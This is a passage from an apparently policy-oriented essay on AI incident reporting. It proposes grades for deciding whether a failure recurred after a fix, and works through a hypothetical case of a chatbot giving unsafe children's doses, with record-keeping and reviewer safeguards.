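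Another choice is who can report. Accepting reports from a wider range of people gives a fuller picture but also produces more duplicates. For example, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Anonymity encourages people to come forward but makes it harder to tell whether two people are describing the same event.

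Wei and Heim also warn that a system designed for learning often works badly for holding companies accountable, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system (Wei and Heim 2026, the later version of their paper). An AI developer might likewise admit a failed fix more readily to a body that can't punish it. But a regulator that may have to order a pause can't depend on voluntary admissions, so it would also need compulsory reports.

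Wei and Heim leave the details of reporting forms to other work, including the OECD's common reporting framework for incidents and a proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2025) for standard reports of flaws in general-purpose AI. A common incident format would make it easier to tell whether reports from two countries describe the same event, and a flaw report made after a fix could show that the failure is still possible. Neither could establish a recurrence without the date of the fix and the version the user was running.

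### Suspected, probable, confirmed

The standard below is a synthesis of practices from drug safety, software security and vehicle recalls. No regulator, company or database has adopted it. Like the WHO-UMC grades for drug reactions, it grades individual events by the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Is it a separate event? | Is it the same failure? | Did it happen after the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
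| Suspected | It doesn't match any known event | The visible result is similar | Nothing places it before the fix |
| Probable | Its date, place or people set it apart from known events | It fits a definition written before the fix, and other explanations are less likely | It happened after the developer finished releasing the fix |
| Confirmed | An original record, such as a log, identifies it | An independent reviewer has examined that record and agrees that it fits | The record shows a version that included the fix |

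An event's grade is the lowest it earns in any column. If a hospital has thoroughly documented an overdose but nobody knows which version of the chatbot the parent used, the recurrence can be graded no higher than "probable".

A suspected recurrence is normally enough to reopen an investigation and, if the harm is severe, to pause the affected function. A probable recurrence might justify a wider pause. Companies can check these rules against their own records. For example, if a quarter of suspected recurrences turn out to be real, a suspected recurrence meets the 10% and 20% thresholds in the dosing case but not the 60% threshold.

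Whether a confirmed recurrence means the fix failed depends on what the developer promised. If it promised that the chatbot would never give a dose for a child, one confirmed case is enough to show it broke that promise. If it promised to make such answers rarer, an evaluator has to compare the rates before and after the fix.

Neither judgment is possible without some basic records. Here is a minimum set for the dosing chatbot:

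| Item | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition, written before the fix | The chatbot gives a dose that is unsafe for the child's stated age or weight | Changing the definition to suit the result |
| Fix date and version | Instruction added in version 12 on 1 April | Blaming the fix for answers from versions without it |
| Event date | When the chatbot gave the answer, and when the child took the dose | Treating a late complaint as a new event |
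| Exposure | Conversations about children's doses, by month and version | Mistaking heavier use for greater danger |
| Matching rule | Complaints with the same conversation link describe one event | Counting duplicates, or discarding real repeats |
| Independent reviewer | A pharmacist from outside the company, with access to the logs | Letting the developer judge its own repair |

### The five complaints again

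When the five complaints arrive in July, the developer knows only that they concern dangerous dosing advice. Suppose it considers the four original explanations equally likely: one child in June, five families in June, five kidney patients, or conversations from March. Only the first two involve a recurrence, so the probability of a recurrence is 50%. That is high enough to reopen the investigation and pause answers about children's doses, but too low to pause the whole chatbot or declare that the fix failed.

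The developer then retrieves the conversations and finds a mix:

| Complaint | What the records show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A mother and a pharmacist wrote about the same conversation on 12 June, in a version with the instruction | One recurrence, confirmed once the reviewer agrees |
| 3 | Another child got an adult dose on 20 June, from an old version of the app without the instruction | The same failure, but the fix had not reached this user |
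| 4 | An adult with kidney disease got the standard dose in June | A different failure |
| 5 | A child got an adult dose in March | The event came before the fix |

So the five complaints describe four events, one of which is a recurrence. The developer still needs to act on complaint 3 by getting the fix to people using the old app.

To find out whether the rate changed, the reviewer returns to the logs, which showed 10 bad answers in 200,000 conversations before the fix. Suppose the reviewer checks 300,000 later conversations in the same way, all from versions with the instruction, and finds three bad answers, including the one on 12 June. The rate has fallen by 80%, from 5 per 100,000 conversations to 1. With so few events, the exact 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 22% to 96%.

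The instruction seems to have helped, so the developer should probably keep it. The developer should also add a second safeguard, such as software that checks every dose before the user sees it.

### Burden, secrecy and missing evidence

A developer with thousands of complaints can't investigate them all this thoroughly. At half an hour each, 2,000 complaints a month would take 1,000 hours. Staff could instead investigate the 40 most severe complaints and a random sample of 100 others in 70 hours. Several items in the minimum record describe the fix rather than the complaint, so staff write them only once. The European Commission similarly says it limits reports to serious incidents to avoid flooding authorities with information that requires no action. Article 73 also lets companies send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

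Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing a filter's exact rules could help people get around it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its officials must leave trade secrets out of their annual summaries. An independent reviewer could read the confidential logs and publish only the grades, dates and counts. Exposure is harder to publish because the number of conversations may be commercially sensitive. The company could publish the percentage change in the rate, with its uncertainty interval, but readers would have to trust the reviewer's arithmetic. Readers would still learn more from this than from NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of Waymo's school bus incidents came after the update.

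A company could also define a failure so narrowly that nothing would count as a repeat. Writing the definition before the fix doesn't fully prevent this, because the company may expect the fix to be weak and choose a narrow definition anyway. It would help to write both a broad definition and a narrow one, with examples of what each includes, and have the reviewer approve them before the fix goes live. For the dosing chatbot, an unsafe dose of ibuprofen for a child might count under the broad definition but not the narrow one, and a kidney patient's overdose might count under neither. The company could then publish the number of repeats under each definition. If publishing the definitions would reveal a weakness, it could leave a dated copy with the reviewer instead.

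Sometimes nobody can establish the cause. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty unavoidable, and one of the AIID's classification schemes separates known causes from likely or possible ones. The medical device form has codes for inconclusive investigations. An analyst who doesn't know the cause can still grade an event by its visible result and publish a range that allows for the unresolved cases.

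Missing evidence shouldn't automatically count in a developer's favor, because the developer could then make itself look better by deleting its logs. If the developer has lost records that it should have kept, an event that otherwise looks like a recurrence should remain "probable" in the published figures.
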